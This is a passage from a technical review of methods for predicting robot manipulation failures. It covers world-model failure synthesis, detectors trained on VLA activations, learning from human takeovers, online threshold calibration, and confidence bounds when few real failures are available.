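*Learning Actionable Manipulation Recovery via Counterfactual Failure Synthesis* (Li, Lei and colleagues, 2026) presents Dream2Fix, which uses a world model called Ctrl-World to generate failure videos from recordings of real successes. It alters the movements around the moments when the gripper opens or closes, so that the gripper closes late, closes weakly, stays open, or is off to one side by a random amount. The researchers chose these four failures because current world models can reproduce them reliably, so they aren't necessarily the most common failures on real robots.

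Four automatic checks filter the videos. The first uses a vision-language model to compare each video with the original success and check whether the task failed and whether the images are badly distorted. The second uses a network that infers the arm's movement from pairs of images, to test whether the arm moved as instructed. The third estimates the joint angles and rejects impossible positions and speeds. The last follows 100 points through the video and rejects flicker and sudden jumps. About 58% of the videos passed, which left over 120,000 pairs of a failure and its correction. The correction follows from the alteration. For example, if the program moved the gripper left, the robot should move it right.

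Only the vision-language model evaluates what happened to the object, and it checks for task failure without checking whether the object would really have moved that way.

The researchers trained a vision-language model on these videos and tested it on generated videos and on 100 recordings of a real arm:

| | Outcome judged correctly, generated videos | Outcome judged correctly, real recordings | Correction score, real recordings |
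|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 57% | 93% | 0.18 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B trained on Dream2Fix | 95% | 82% | 0.47 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 68% | 98% | 0.37 |

Training made the model better at suggesting corrections but worse at telling success from failure on a real robot. The untrained model's 93% score may overstate its ability, because the real recordings were collected as a test set of failures, and a model that labels nearly everything a failure would score well on them. Even so, the result gives no reason to expect that training on this data would produce a better failure detector.

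### StressDream: steering towards a chosen outcome

The same robot movements can end in success or failure. If a robot drops an open bag of coffee beans into a container, the beans may or may not spill. In a diffusion world model, once the starting image and movements are fixed, the initial noise determines the whole video, including whether the beans spill. *StressDream* (Seo, Veer et al., 2026) searches for noise that leads to an outcome described in words.

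They show the generated video to a vision-language model, ask whether the beans spilled, and adjust the noise to increase

log p(yes) − log p(no) − penalty(noise).

The penalty keeps the noise similar to the noise used to train the world model. In the manipulation model, the noise consists of 57,600 random numbers, so its length is nearly always close to √57,600 = 240, and the penalty grows as the length moves away from that. Other terms penalise unusual spatial patterns and correlations between the numbers. In a test on a simulated car with random steering errors, the method without the penalty often produced crashes that could not have happened.

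On 100 real failed attempts at six tasks, steering raised the share of generated videos that also ended in failure from 54% to 94%. Seo and colleagues use these videos to evaluate and improve policies, not to train failure predictors. An engineer could train a predictor on them, but steering shows only that a failure is possible according to the world model, not how likely it is, so the share of steered videos that fail can't be used as a base rate. Each video can also take several minutes to generate.

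StressDream also needs real failures. The researchers first trained its world model on 100 to 250 remotely operated attempts per task, including failed ones. When they tried to steer a driving model trained without any collisions toward a crash, the other car vanished instead.

### FailureGen: moving a recorded failure into another scene

Santhosh and colleagues at NVIDIA built FailureGen, which takes its altered movements from real failures. They call the recording of a failure the donor and the recording of a success, which provides the new scene, the host.

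They first adapt a world model, Cosmos3-Nano, to the robot that stacks reels of electronic components, using 66 recordings, of which 29 are failures. In about half of the training examples the model generates video from movements, and in the rest it infers movements from video. This mix should make the generated video match the arms' movements more closely. Each example lasts 3.2 seconds and combines an overhead view with two wrist views. Twenty numbers describe each movement, ten per arm: three for the change in position, six for rotation and one for the gripper.

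Vision-language models then mark where each failure begins and ends, and people can correct the marks. The researchers match donors with hosts at the same step of the task, where the robot and objects are in compatible positions.

Next comes the transfer. The data describe each movement relative to the arm's current pose, so the donor's movements can continue from wherever the host's arm happens to be. Leaving aside the smoothing at the joins and optional shifts in position, the new sequence is

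ãₜ = donor movement at step u + (t − τ), for τ ≤ t < τ + L,
ãₜ = host movement at step t, otherwise,

where the transferred segment starts at step u in the donor and step τ in the host, and lasts L steps. The world model receives this sequence, the host's first image and a neutral description of the task that doesn't mention a failure.

The same movements can have a different result in the new scene. A reel that fell to the table in the donor may hit the edge of a bin, or stay in the gripper. The researchers therefore label each video by what it shows, using the same procedure as for the real recordings, and human reviewers remove unsuitable videos.

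They paired 27 donors with two hosts each and generated two videos per pair, which gave 108 candidates. Of these, 75 became failure clips for training. The intended failure occurred in 69 of the clips, and the other six showed a different failure and were labelled accordingly. The reviewers removed only 9.8% of videos across all the experiments with this robot, so many of the 33 unused candidates were probably coherent videos in which nothing went wrong.

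### Five more failures out of 36

The researchers trained a detector on the real recordings with and without the 75 clips. It looks at 1.2 seconds of video and decides whether a failure is under way at the end. They tested it on a separate recording session:

| | Failure events caught | Average precision | Failure-free episodes with a false alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| No training on this task | 25 of 36 | 0.04 | 41 of 41 |
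| Real recordings | 28 of 36 | 0.41 | 5 of 41 |
| Real recordings and FailureGen | 33 of 36 | 0.51 | 0 of 41 |

The second row shows the better of the two detectors trained only on real data in the earlier comparison of class ratios. The detector trained with generated clips caught more failures and raised fewer false alarms. Moving the threshold alone can't do both, so the detector probably ranks moments better.

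But these counts are small. Even if the third detector caught everything the second did and five more, two equally good detectors that disagreed on five events would have a 1 in 16 chance of all five favoring the same detector. The same calculation applies to the five false alarms. With no false alarms in 41 episodes, the true false-alarm rate could still be about 7%. At the packing arm's 5% failure rate, only about 41% of alarms would then be real.

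Besides the generated clips, the second and third detectors also differed in their balance of failure and normal moments and in their number of training updates. The third trained on 233 failure moments and 233 normal moments for 295 updates, while the second trained on 105 failure moments and 525 normal moments for 400 updates. Extra updates can't explain the third detector's lead, since it had fewer. Still, a fairer comparison would replace the generated moments with repeated real ones and keep everything else the same.

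The test labels are also a concern because people reviewed only some of them, and the researchers corrected labels and excluded recordings after inspecting false positives. They scored every detector on the same final labels, which makes the comparison fairer. But checking only the false positives can remove apparent false alarms without uncovering failures that every detector missed. The corrections would also favour one detector if most of the inspected alarms came from it.

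Santhosh and colleagues also tested two sizes of the vision-language model Qwen3-VL on three tasks from ViFailback, a dataset of robot failures. The catch rates were:

| | 2B, real only | 2B, with FailureGen | 8B, real only | 8B, with FailureGen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Object into a box | 93.3% | 100% | 98.3% | 100% |
| Vial and test tube into a rack | 53.3% | 53.3% | 43.3% | 48.3% |
| Can into a drawer | 82.5% | 96.7% | 94.2% | 96.7% |

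On the rack task, the smaller model didn't improve at all and the larger one still missed more than half the failures. The generated videos, or the detectors, may not capture details as fine as whether a tube is in its slot or just beside it. The researchers picked these three tasks after an initial screening, so other tasks may benefit less.

The published percentages are consistent with a test set of 120 failures and 15 successes per task, with every success judged correctly. If so, the larger model detected six more of the 120 failures on the rack task, and the false-alarm rate for each task is based on 15 recordings. With that split, a model that labeled every recording a failure would be right 89% of the time, while the best accuracy on the rack task was 58.5%.

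### More scenes, but the same failures

With three failures and 57 successes, the packing arm's owner could form up to 171 donor-host pairs. If all three failures were off-centre grasps, the generated videos might show the part falling in many ways, but would be unlikely to show it sticking to the gripper. An owner with no failures would have no donors. *Beyond Successful Robot Demonstrations* (2026) describes synthesising failures without failure demonstrations as an open problem.

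FailureGen also changes the mix of failures. Missed pickups made up 10 of the 29 real failures used for training (34%) but 18 of the 75 generated clips (24%), while drops during the handover rose from 28% to 40%. The final detector caught every slip and drop in the test, and the only failures it didn't catch were three missed pickups. Three cases are too few to prove that the mix was the cause, but an engineer could easily generate more clips of whichever failures a detector misses on validation data.

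A detector can learn to recognise generated images, just as it can learn to recognise a perturbation. In the reel experiment, all the generated moments used for training were failures and all the normal moments were real. Recognising generated images wouldn't help on real test recordings, so it can't explain the improvement, but it could have made the improvement smaller. The ViFailback experiments included some generated videos of successful work as well as failures.

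### When the world model shows success instead

A world model trained mostly on successes may learn that a part in the gripper always ends up in the box. *MiraBench* (Yang, Shen and colleagues, 2026) calls this optimism bias and measures it as the share of failure-inducing movements for which the generated video shows success.

Xu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *World Models Dream of Success*, give a simple reason why ordinary training permits it. Suppose each scene x in the data occurs with only one action, a = π(x). For any outcome predictor f(x, a), the predictor

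h(x) = f(x, π(x))

ignores the action and fits the data equally well. Nothing in the data forces the model to learn what a different action would have done. This doesn't prove that trained models ignore actions, so it has to be tested.

MiraBench tests it by altering successful movements in six ways, such as halving the grip, opening the hand while carrying or tilting the wrist. A vision-language model compares late frames of the normal and altered videos. If the object ends up in much the same place or state in both, the test counts that as optimism. The benchmark reports the opposite, the share of failures preserved:

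| | Tasks completed with normal movements | Failures preserved |
|---|---|---|
| DreamDojo 2B | 14% | 48.7% |
| DreamDojo 2B, further trained on successes | 92% | 23.1% |
| DreamDojo 14B | 18% | 12.8% |
| DreamDojo 14B, further trained on successes | 92% | 12.8% |
| Cosmos-GR1 2B | 68% | 17.5% |
| Wan 2.1, controlled by text | 58% | 87.2% |

Training on successes made the smaller DreamDojo much better at normal work but halved the share of failures it preserved. A larger model didn't help. The scores are consistent with about 39 test cases per model, which implies that the smaller DreamDojo went from preserving 19 failures to 9.

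The measurement has weaknesses. The automatic judge agreed with people 87.8% of the time, and it checks whether two videos match, which isn't quite the same as whether the task succeeded. More seriously, Yang and colleagues assume, without testing, that every altered movement would fail. Xu, Hu and colleagues tested similarly altered movements in a simulator, at several strengths, and 1,196 of 1,680 attempts succeeded. Some of the predictions that appear optimistic in MiraBench may therefore be correct.

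But the bias toward success also appears when the failures are real. Xu, Hu and colleagues adapted Ctrl-World to a real robot's workspace using only successful attempts, then gave it the movements from 71 real attempts that had failed to move a cup. In 65 cases, the predicted image was closer to the recorded success than to the recorded failure. This measure somewhat exaggerates the problem. In a later test on 15 failures, it counted 13 predictions as successes, while human raters counted 8.

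*Beyond the Happy Path* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested Cosmos3-Nano, the model behind FailureGen, before any adaptation. On simulated interactions that included many failed grasps, the model's error in predicting where the gripper went was 38% lower than the error from repeating the first image, but its error for the object was only 3% lower. The model had learned a good deal about how the gripper moves but very little about how objects respond.

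### Teaching the world model to fail

Yang and colleagues suggest training on failures, using objectives that contrast successful and failing movements, and building in physical constraints. The other two groups tested the first suggestion. In Xu, Hu and colleagues' method, CureWM, the robot carries out altered versions of successful movements, and the world model trains on the results. On 30 held-out cup movements that had failed, the number of success-like predictions fell from 27 to 10. The training set included 90 failed physical attempts, so the method still requires some of the real failures that generated video was meant to avoid. Zhao and colleagues used simulated failures instead and cut Cosmos3-Nano's object error by 28%, though on real failures they measured only how closely the generated images matched the recordings.

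A world model can also become too pessimistic. On one set of simulated tasks, CureWM cut the share of failures that the model rated as likely successes from 80% to 30%, but the share of successes it rated as failures rose from 31% to 38%. On another set, the model rated only 2.5% of failures as successes, but it also rated 99% of successes as failures.

FailureGen trains its world model on real failures and never labels a video as a failure if the reel stays in the gripper. These protections may be enough for a detector, which only has to learn what a falling reel looks like, but a predictor has to learn which early movements lead to a fall. If the world model wrongly shows a bad grasp holding and the engineer keeps that video as a success, the predictor learns that the bad grasp is safe. If the engineer discards the video, the training data will lack the failures that the world model can't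 portray.

The engineer can check the adapted model by giving it the first image and the movements from real failures it hasn't trained on, then counting how many of the videos show a failure. The engineer should do the same with successes, to catch a model that shows failure every time. The packing arm's owner has only three failures, and any used to adapt the model can't be used for this check.

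## Learning from a few real failures and from human takeovers

A classifier trained on raw camera images has to learn what a gripper looks like before it can learn what a bad grasp looks like, and three failures are far too few for that. A VLA has already learned much of this from the images, text and robot recordings it was trained on. Its internal activations, the numbers that each layer passes to the next, summarise the scene, the instruction and the movement the policy is about to make. A small classifier trained on those activations only has to learn which of them go with failure, so it needs far fewer examples.

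### A small network on the policy's features

*SAFE* takes the activations from a VLA's last layer, just before the policy turns them into actions, and combines them into one vector e for each step. A network with one or two layers turns e into a risk score. The only training label is whether the whole rollout failed. The network trains in under a minute and adds less than a millisecond per step.

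There are two versions. The simpler one scores each step separately and adds up the results,

sₜ = σ(g(e₁)) + … + σ(g(eₜ)),

where g is the network and σ squeezes its output to between 0 and 1. Training pushes sₜ up towards t in failed rollouts and down towards 0 in successful ones. The recurrent version reads the steps in order, keeps a memory of earlier ones and outputs a single probability. Both use class weights.

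One network covers all tasks, in the hope that failures produce similar activations in the policy whatever the task. This was partly true in simulation. With π0-FAST, a variant of the VLA π0, activations from failed rollouts gathered in one region across tasks. The policy's main failure there was to become unstable and swing the arm out of view, which would look much the same in any task. A similar plot of activations from the real arm showed no clear separation between failed and successful rollouts.

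To test transfer, *SAFE* held out 3 of the 10 tasks in LIBERO's long-task suite and trained on 210 rollouts of the other seven. With π0, which succeeds on 85% of rollouts, that gives only about 31 failures. On the real arm, 3 of 13 tasks were held out. These are the AUROCs:

| | Simpler version, training tasks | Simpler version, unseen tasks | Recurrent version, unseen tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA, LIBERO | 0.73 | 0.73 | 0.72 |
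| π0-FAST, LIBERO | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.84 |
| π0, LIBERO | 0.74 | 0.73 | 0.71 |
| π0, SimplerEnv | 0.90 | 0.85 | 0.80 |
| π0-FAST, real arm | 0.87 | 0.64 | 0.59 |

In simulation, the simpler version performs almost as well on new tasks, although the results depend heavily on which tasks are held out. On the real arm, it loses most of its advantage over guessing, even though the ten training tasks included 300 failures. *SAFE* suggests that the real tasks were more diverse, so their failures had less in common. If so, adding failures from other tasks helps only when those tasks fail in similar ways.

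The same problem affects the alarm threshold. When the researchers calibrated it on training tasks and applied it to new ones, the false-alarm rate stayed near its target in two of the five settings and exceeded it in the other three.

### Most of a failed rollout can be normal

According to *FailureSpot* (2026), lightweight detectors for VLAs usually learn from data in which every step of a failed rollout is labelled "failure". If the packing arm's gripper closes off-centre at second 40 of a two-minute rollout, a third of those labels describe ordinary packing.

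Labelling every frame of a failed rollout as a failure would do little harm with enough data. An ordinary scene at second 10 appears in both successful and failed rollouts, so the network would learn to predict the base rate of failure for it. With only three failures, the network can instead memorise whatever those recordings happened to share at second 10, such as the afternoon light.

The running total in the simpler version of *SAFE* may add to the problem. For a failed rollout of T steps, the loss is

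Σₜ (t − sₜ) = Σₖ (T − k + 1) × (1 − σ(g(eₖ))).

In a rollout of T steps, the first step's score counts T times and the last step's counts once, because each score is included in the running total from that step onward. Training therefore puts the most weight on early steps, which are the least likely to show anything wrong. The same weights apply to successful rollouts, so the effects of ordinary early steps partly cancel out, but only if there are enough successful and failed rollouts.

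*ReAP* labels the steps of a failed rollout with values that rise steadily from 0 at the start to 1 at the end. Early steps therefore get low values, but the labels don't depend on when the mistake happened. *Hide-and-Seek in Trajectories* (Park, Li and colleagues, 2026) trains the network to find that moment itself, using two losses that compare scores with each other.

The first loss compares a failed rollout with a successful one:

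L₁ = max(0, m₁ − max sₜ(failed) + max sₜ(successful)).

The loss pushes the highest score in the failed rollout to exceed the highest score in the successful one by a margin m₁. If those peaks are 0.7 and 0.4 and the margin is 1, the loss is 0.7. Training can reduce the loss by raising the failed rollout's peak or lowering the successful one's, but the loss doesn't directly change the scores at other steps. The predictor is therefore trained to give a high score to at least one step of a failed rollout and to no step of a successful one.

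The second loss works within a failed rollout. It takes the step with the sharpest rise in score as the start of the failure and compares the averages on either side:

L₂ = max(0, m₂ − mean score from that step on + mean score before it).

The network trains on L₁ alone for the first 50 of 300 passes through the data, because the sharpest rise means little until the scores begin to separate. After that, it trains on L₁ + λL₂, where λ is the weight on L₂.

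To check whether this helps, Park and colleagues trained the same network with the outcome copied to every step. Balanced accuracy fell by about 19 percentage points with both OpenVLA and π0. Most of the gain came from the first loss, and the second added 2 points with OpenVLA and 3 with π0.

The estimated starts were also close to those GPT-5.2 marked from the full videos. With OpenVLA, failures began on average 42% of the way through the rollout by the network's estimate and 40% by GPT-5.2's. With π0, the figures were 47% and 48%. Human reviewers agreed with 91% of GPT-5.2's times. Training with those times instead of the network's estimates made no real difference on unseen tasks with OpenVLA and raised balanced accuracy from 0.89 to 0.92 with π0, so an engineer would gain little by marking the start of every failure by hand.

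On unseen tasks, the balanced accuracies were:

| | Hide-and-Seek | *SAFE*, simpler version | logpZO, given failures | STAC | Action-chunk entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA, LIBERO | 0.83 | 0.78 | 0.55 | 0.62 | 0.60 |
| π0, LIBERO | 0.89 | 0.80 | 0.68 | 0.49 | 0.61 |
| π0.5, VLABench | 0.71 | 0.64 | 0.67 | 0.59 | 0.59 |
| π0.5, real arm, cubes | 0.91 | 0.80 | 0.66 | not run | not run |
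| π0.5, real arm, kitchen objects | 0.97 | 0.88 | 0.84 | not run | not run |

Hide-and-Seek leads in every row, even though it was trained on few failures. Its 210 training rollouts for π0 included about 33 failures, and each real-arm predictor was trained on 72 rollouts, of which fewer than 30 failed. The real-arm results look excellent, but each test used only 40 rollouts of a single unseen task.

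Among the failures it caught on unseen LIBERO tasks, Hide-and-Seek raised the alarm before the marked start of the failure, by an average of 2% of the rollout with OpenVLA and 5% with π0. On a two-minute packing job, that would be two to six seconds. With OpenVLA, the simpler version of *SAFE* raised the alarm an average of 27% of the rollout after the marked start. These are averages, so some of Hide-and-Seek's alarms came after the failure had begun.

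### How much the failures add

It would be easy to read the logpZO column as showing that training on failures beats scores fitted only on successes. But both papers gave their novelty baselines failures too. They fitted one model to successful rollouts and another to failed ones, and used the difference as the score:

s = distance from successes − distance from failures.

The only baselines that didn't train on failures were those that score just the policy's actions, such as STAC and action-chunk entropy. On unseen tasks in simulation, Hide-and-Seek beat the best of four such methods by 12 to 16 points, depending on the VLA. In the *SAFE* tests, action-only methods sometimes did best. On unseen LIBERO tasks, STAC had the highest AUROC with π0-FAST (0.85), and the variance of the gripper command had the highest with π0 (0.75). But STAC scored only 0.48 with π0, so nobody could have known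 beforehand which of the two to use.

Even these comparisons have limitations. Both groups used labelled rollouts to choose settings for the baselines, which an engineer with no failure examples couldn't do. They also drew only 10 action chunks per decision, whereas STAC's developers drew 32 or 256, so the action-based methods may have done worse than they would have with more samples.

*ReAP* compares *SAFE* with FIPER, which is designed to learn only from successes. With OpenVLA, FIPER had a balanced accuracy of 0.81, compared with 0.69 for the simpler version of *SAFE*, but FIPER raised alarms later, at 81% of the rollout instead of 64% (a missed failure counts as 100%). With π0, both scored 0.87, and *SAFE* again raised alarms sooner. The progress probe described earlier, another success-only method, matched *SAFE* on unseen tasks.

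Jadhav, Beriwala and colleagues (2026) make the most direct comparison in *Streaming Failure Forecasting*. They started each simulated test with 140 rollouts in normal conditions. They built a novelty score, the Mahalanobis distance, from the successful rollouts, and trained two networks, a small one of their own and the simpler version of *SAFE*, on all 140, including the failures. They then changed the lighting, the objects, the camera position or the robot itself, and measured AUROC on the rollouts that followed. The second column gives the failure rate in normal conditions, which indicates how many failures the two networks learned from.

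| Test suite | Failure rate | Novelty, successes only | Researchers' own network | *SAFE* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIBERO-Goal | 12% | 0.81 | 0.70 | 0.73 |
| LIBERO-Plus | 13% | 0.80 | 0.78 | 0.80 |
| LIBERO-Spatial, new starting scenes | 17% | 0.76 | 0.72 | 0.73 |
| LIBERO-Spatial, different policy | 22% | 0.63 | 0.66 | 0.60 |
| LIBERO-10 | 26% | 0.66 | 0.71 | 0.74 |

Novelty beat the researchers' own network on the three suites with the fewest failures and lost on the two with the most. This would be expected if a trained predictor needs a few dozen failures to outperform novelty, since 12% of 140 rollouts is about 17 failures and 26% is about 36. But the suites also differ in their tasks, and chance alone would produce this split one time in ten. When the comparison includes predictors that kept learning during the test, novelty comes first only on LIBERO-Goal.

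The packing arm's owner has three failures, far fewer than any of these experiments used. The owner should probably start with a score built only from successful runs and keep the three failures to check it.

### Takeovers as labels

A supervised robot produces another kind of label each time a person takes control. Jadhav and colleagues describe a line of work called Sirius. In each round, the robot works, people intervene when necessary, and engineers then retrain both the policy and its failure predictors on the interventions.

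Takeovers can also help to train a value function, a model that estimates how well the rollout is likely to end from the current state. A low or falling value then serves as the warning. Gokmen, Ho and Khansari (2023), in *Asking for Help*, built one for a mobile robot that opens latched doors. People first watched an early policy and labelled each rollout r = 1 for success or r = −1 for failure. Each step then received the target

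G = r × γ^Δ,

where Δ is the distance to the end of the rollout and γ is slightly below 1. A second output on the policy's own network learned to predict G. Whenever the robot asked for help, a person could demonstrate the right movement, and the next policy and value function trained on everything collected so far.

This target also reduces the labelling problem. Suppose the packing arm makes one decision per second and γ = 0.95. In a rollout that fails at second 120, the target is −0.60 ten seconds before the end and only −0.004 at second 10, so the early steps are treated as almost neutral. The method works less well if the part slips at second 55 and the arm keeps going until the time limit, because the target at the slip is only −0.04. Gokmen and colleagues also tried measuring distance by how much the image or the robot's joints change. That would help when a robot gets stuck, since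 standing still adds much less to the distance.

They report that over more than 2,000 real rollouts, the robot asked for help on 81% of failures and 14% of successes, and that 86% of its requests were justified. These figures don't fit the policy's stated success rate of 85%, at which only about half of the requests would be justified. The figures would agree if about half of the evaluated rollouts had failed. At the packing arm's failure rate, the same catch rate and false-alarm rate would mean that about one request in four was justified.

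A more recent example is π*0.6, a VLA from Physical Intelligence. According to Sa, Stulov and Bhageria (2026) in *ValueFormer*, the model's value function learns from the policy's own rollouts and from human interventions, and estimates how many steps remain. It mainly serves to improve the policy, and no operator sees its warnings while the robot is running. But Jadhav and colleagues point out that such a value function is itself a failure predictor, which the developers retrain between rounds.

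Sa and colleagues use takeovers more directly. At Chef Robotics, where they work, a two-armed robot assembles sandwiches, and the control station already records when a person is steering. That record can't be used as a label as it is, because people react late and because the movements during a takeover are the person's, not the policy's. They therefore label as failing the period from 1.5 seconds before each takeover begins to 3 seconds after. They leave the 3.5 seconds before that period out of training, because it's unclear whether the mistake had started.

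They collected 134 rollouts with 333 takeovers, held out 24 rollouts, and compared a predictor trained on hand-marked mistakes with one that also learned from takeovers:

| | Hand-marked mistakes | With takeovers added |
|---|---|---|
| AUROC for single frames | 0.69 | 0.94 |
| Average precision | 0.38 | 0.82 |
| Mistakes flagged before the operator reacted | 35% | 95% |
| Median warning before the takeover | 1.2 s | 2.4 s |

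Using the takeovers improves the predictor without extra labelling time, though much of the improvement may come from learning to imitate the operators. The test labels also came from takeovers, so the first two rows measure agreement with the moments when people intervened, as the researchers acknowledge. The warning times look less impressive because the researchers also found that predictions lag the true failure by several seconds. The predictor therefore warns before the operator intervenes but after the mistake has happened. The comparison also allowed false alarms on 5% of frames, or about seven frames in a typical sandwich-making run of 73 seconds.

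Operators' judgments of failure are also biased. *MILE* (2025) models a person's decision to intervene as depending on their prediction of whether the robot will fail. Gokmen and colleagues found that people tend to intervene too early, because the robot's movements look strange to them, or too late, because a safe situation turns dangerous within moments. A predictor trained on takeovers will learn both timing errors.

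### What a takeover hides

Once a person takes over, nobody can know whether the robot would have failed. Suppose that, left alone, the packing arm would fail 3 of 60 rollouts. A supervisor steps in before two of these failures and also interrupts four rollouts that would have succeeded. The owner's records now show 53 unaided successes, 1 failure and 6 takeovers, and the data depend on how the owner labels the takeovers:

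| Takeovers labelled as | Failures in the data | Apparent base rate |
|---|---|---|
| Failures | 7, of which 3 are real | 12% |
| Successes, because the person finished the job | 1 | 1.7% |
| Nothing (discarded) | 1 | 1.9% |

None of these gives the true base rate of 5%. Better supervision makes the shortage of failures worse, because a supervisor who always intervenes in time leaves no recorded failures. If the supervisor misses a few, those are unrepresentative, since they are the ones the supervisor didn't anticipate.

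Unnecessary takeovers are especially harmful to training. *The Geometry of Learning to Avoid Interventions* (2026) examines robots that learn from emergency stops. When the supervisor misses a dangerous moment, the training signal gets weaker but keeps the same form. But an unneeded stop ends the rollout, so nobody sees what would have happened next. If the packing arm's supervisor always stops it when it holds a part at an angle, the owner will never learn that angled parts usually go in.

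For harmless tasks, the owner can recover the missing outcomes by randomizing takeovers. When the supervisor asks to step in, the software records the request but randomly lets the arm continue half of the time. The owner then counts each of these continued rollouts twice. In the example, the six requests would produce one observed failure and two observed successes on average. Counting these twice gives two failures and four successes, which restores the true total of 3 failures in 60 rollouts.

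Jadhav and colleagues tried this in simulation with alarms instead of supervisors. They stopped half of the rollouts that raised an alarm and hid their outcomes from the part of the predictor that was still learning. Losing those outcomes hardly mattered, as AUROC changed by between −0.004 and +0.006 without the double counting. Adding the double counting didn't help, and the change was then between −0.019 and +0.002. However, the simulated robots failed often enough to leave plenty of other examples, and the packing arm doesn't.

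### Learning after deployment

If the owner records how every rollout ends, the predictor can keep learning while the robot works. Jadhav and colleagues' Streaming Failure Forecasting method keeps most of the predictor fixed. A network trained before deployment turns the VLA's activations, a constant and the elapsed time into a list of 130 numbers, z. The risk score is the weighted sum θ · z, and only the 130 weights in θ change.

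After each rollout, the method finds the weights that minimise

Σₖ (1/nₖ) Σ (yₖ − θ · z)² + a‖θ − θ₀‖²,

where yₖ is 1 if rollout k failed and 0 if it succeeded, the inner sum covers its nₖ steps, and θ₀ contains the weights from before deployment. (The full version also gradually discounts old rollouts and adds a small penalty on large weights.) Dividing by nₖ gives every rollout the same influence, however long it ran. The second term holds the weights near their starting point until enough outcomes have accumulated to justify a change. The solution is a direct calculation that takes milliseconds and doesn't require storing old rollouts. It does copy each outcome to every step, so the labelling problem remains.

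The researchers tested this on 434 recorded rollouts of four VLAs on real arms. They ran each recording through its policy again to recover the activations, so the predictor never watched a live robot. Each sequence began with 15 rollouts of one task, 10 for fitting and 5 for calibration. Later it switched without warning to another task or another version of the policy. After the switch, the AUROCs were:

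| | Rollouts | Never updated | Refitted from scratch after the switch | Updated after every outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmolVLA | 75 | 0.492 | 0.623 | 0.656 |
| π0.5 | 120 | 0.552 | 0.597 | 0.616 |
| π0 | 149 | 0.581 | 0.626 | 0.688 |
| MolmoAct 2 | 90 | 0.517 | 0.605 | 0.666 |
| Average | 434 | 0.536 | 0.613 | 0.656 |

Over the same period, the fixed predictor scored 0.536 and the continually updated one scored 0.656. The updated predictor improved from 0.53 in the first ten rollouts after a task switch to 0.71 in rollouts 21 to 30, while the fixed one stayed near 0.5. But the fixed predictor is a weak baseline, because it had learned from ten rollouts of a different task and the switch also replaced the policy whose activations it read. An engineer who knows when the task changes would refit the predictor, and continual updating beats refitting by only 0.044.

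Learning also has a drawback when nothing changes. Before the switch, the updated predictor averaged 0.56, below the fixed one at 0.62 and *SAFE* at 0.68. In simulation, however, updating improved results on four of the five test suites, by 0.02 to 0.05.

Progress also depends on how often the robot fails. The researchers used only tasks with at least seven recorded failures. The packing arm fails only once or twice in thirty rollouts, so the same improvement would probably take much longer. Wrong or missing outcome records slow progress further. On the real recordings, reversing a fifth of the outcomes lowered AUROC by 0.036, and leaving out half of them lowered it by 0.060.

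The alarm threshold τ has its own rule. After each successful rollout,

τ ← τ + η × (1 − α) if the alarm sounded, and τ ← τ − η × α if it didn't,

where α is the target false-alarm rate and η the step size. With α = 0.1 and η = 0.05, a false alarm raises the threshold by 0.045 and a quiet success lowers it by 0.005. The two balance when one success in ten sets off the alarm, which is exactly the target.

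Failed rollouts have to be left out when setting the threshold because an alarm on a failure is correct. If 40% of rollouts fail and the predictor catches most of them, it should sound the alarm on far more than a tenth of rollouts. A rule that counted every rollout would treat those catches as errors and raise the threshold until only a tenth of all rollouts triggered the alarm. Jadhav and colleagues tried such a rule on one simulated suite. It caught only 29% of failures, with a false-alarm rate of 0.5%, while the success-only rule caught 94%, with a false-alarm rate of 8%.

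At these settings, the success-only rule keeps the average false-alarm rate over N successes within 21/N of the target, whatever the scores are. For the packing arm, that margin is 37 percentage points after 57 successes, which is too wide to be useful. It falls to 2 points after 1,000 successes, or about 35 hours of packing. Even when the average is close to the target, the false-alarm rate can be high for some periods. It rose to between 19% and 37% when the lighting and the objects changed together. The real recordings are not enough to tell whether the rule works there, because five calibration rollouts are too few to set a 10% threshold.

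The rule also depends on the robot continuing after an alarm. If every alarm stops the arm, a false alarm can't be followed by a recorded success. The threshold then falls by 0.005 after each success without an alarm and never rises, so the arm stops more and more often. Jadhav and colleagues' test with stopped rollouts didn't cover this, because they withheld the outcomes only from the weights. The owner would have to let the robot continue after some alarms, or have a person judge afterwards whether each alarm was justified.

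### Failures these methods still miss

*SAFE* and Hide-and-Seek both held out tasks, not kinds of failure. A new task can still fail in a familiar way, such as a missed grasp, so their results don't show whether a predictor trained on off-centre grasps would notice a part sticking to the gripper. Some failures may hardly affect the features. Park and colleagues warn that features taken from the action side of a VLA may not fully capture perception errors, and that averaging over the robot's joints can discard signs of trouble in one of them.

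When the owner retrains the packing arm, the new policy's activations may not mean what the old policy's did, and a predictor that reads them may have to start again with new failures. In the tests with π0, however, the fixed predictor was about as good after the switch as before, though it was poor both times. *ReAP* avoids part of the problem by using a separate image network that stays the same when the policy changes. The predictor's inputs keep their meaning, but the new policy may still fail in ways that the old one never did.

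Learning from outcomes can't help with a failure that must not happen even once, such as the packing arm hitting a person. A takeover just before contact provides some warning data, but only if the supervisor reacts in time, and the takeover doesn't show whether the arm would have stopped by itself. For such hazards, the owner has to train on manufactured failures, rely on a success-only score, or limit the arm's speed and force so that a missed alarm can't injure anyone.

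## Testing a predictor when few failures are available

Suppose the packing arm's owner builds a predictor without using the three recorded failures, and it then raises an alarm on all three. Its measured catch rate is 100%, but a predictor that catches only half of all failures would also catch all three one time in eight.

If the true catch rate is c and the failures are independent, the chance of catching n out of n is cⁿ. The 95% lower bound is the catch rate at which this chance falls to 5%:

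c = 0.05^(1/n).

If a predictor catches all three failures in a test, the result shows with 95% confidence only that its catch rate is at least 37%. To show a catch rate of at least 90%, the predictor has to catch 29 failures without a miss, because 0.9²⁸ is above 0.05 and 0.9²⁹ is below it. The packing arm fails in 5% of rollouts, so collecting 29 failures takes about 580 rollouts, or 19 hours of packing.

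If the predictor catches only k of the n failures, the bound is the value of c at which the chance of catching k or more is 5%:

Σ n!/(i!(n − i)!) × cⁱ(1 − c)ⁿ⁻ⁱ = 0.05, summed over i from k to n.

| Failures tested | Lower bound, all caught | Lower bound, one missed |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 37% | 14% |
| 5 | 55% | 34% |
| 10 | 74% | 61% |
| 20 | 86% | 78% |
| 29 | 90% | 85% |

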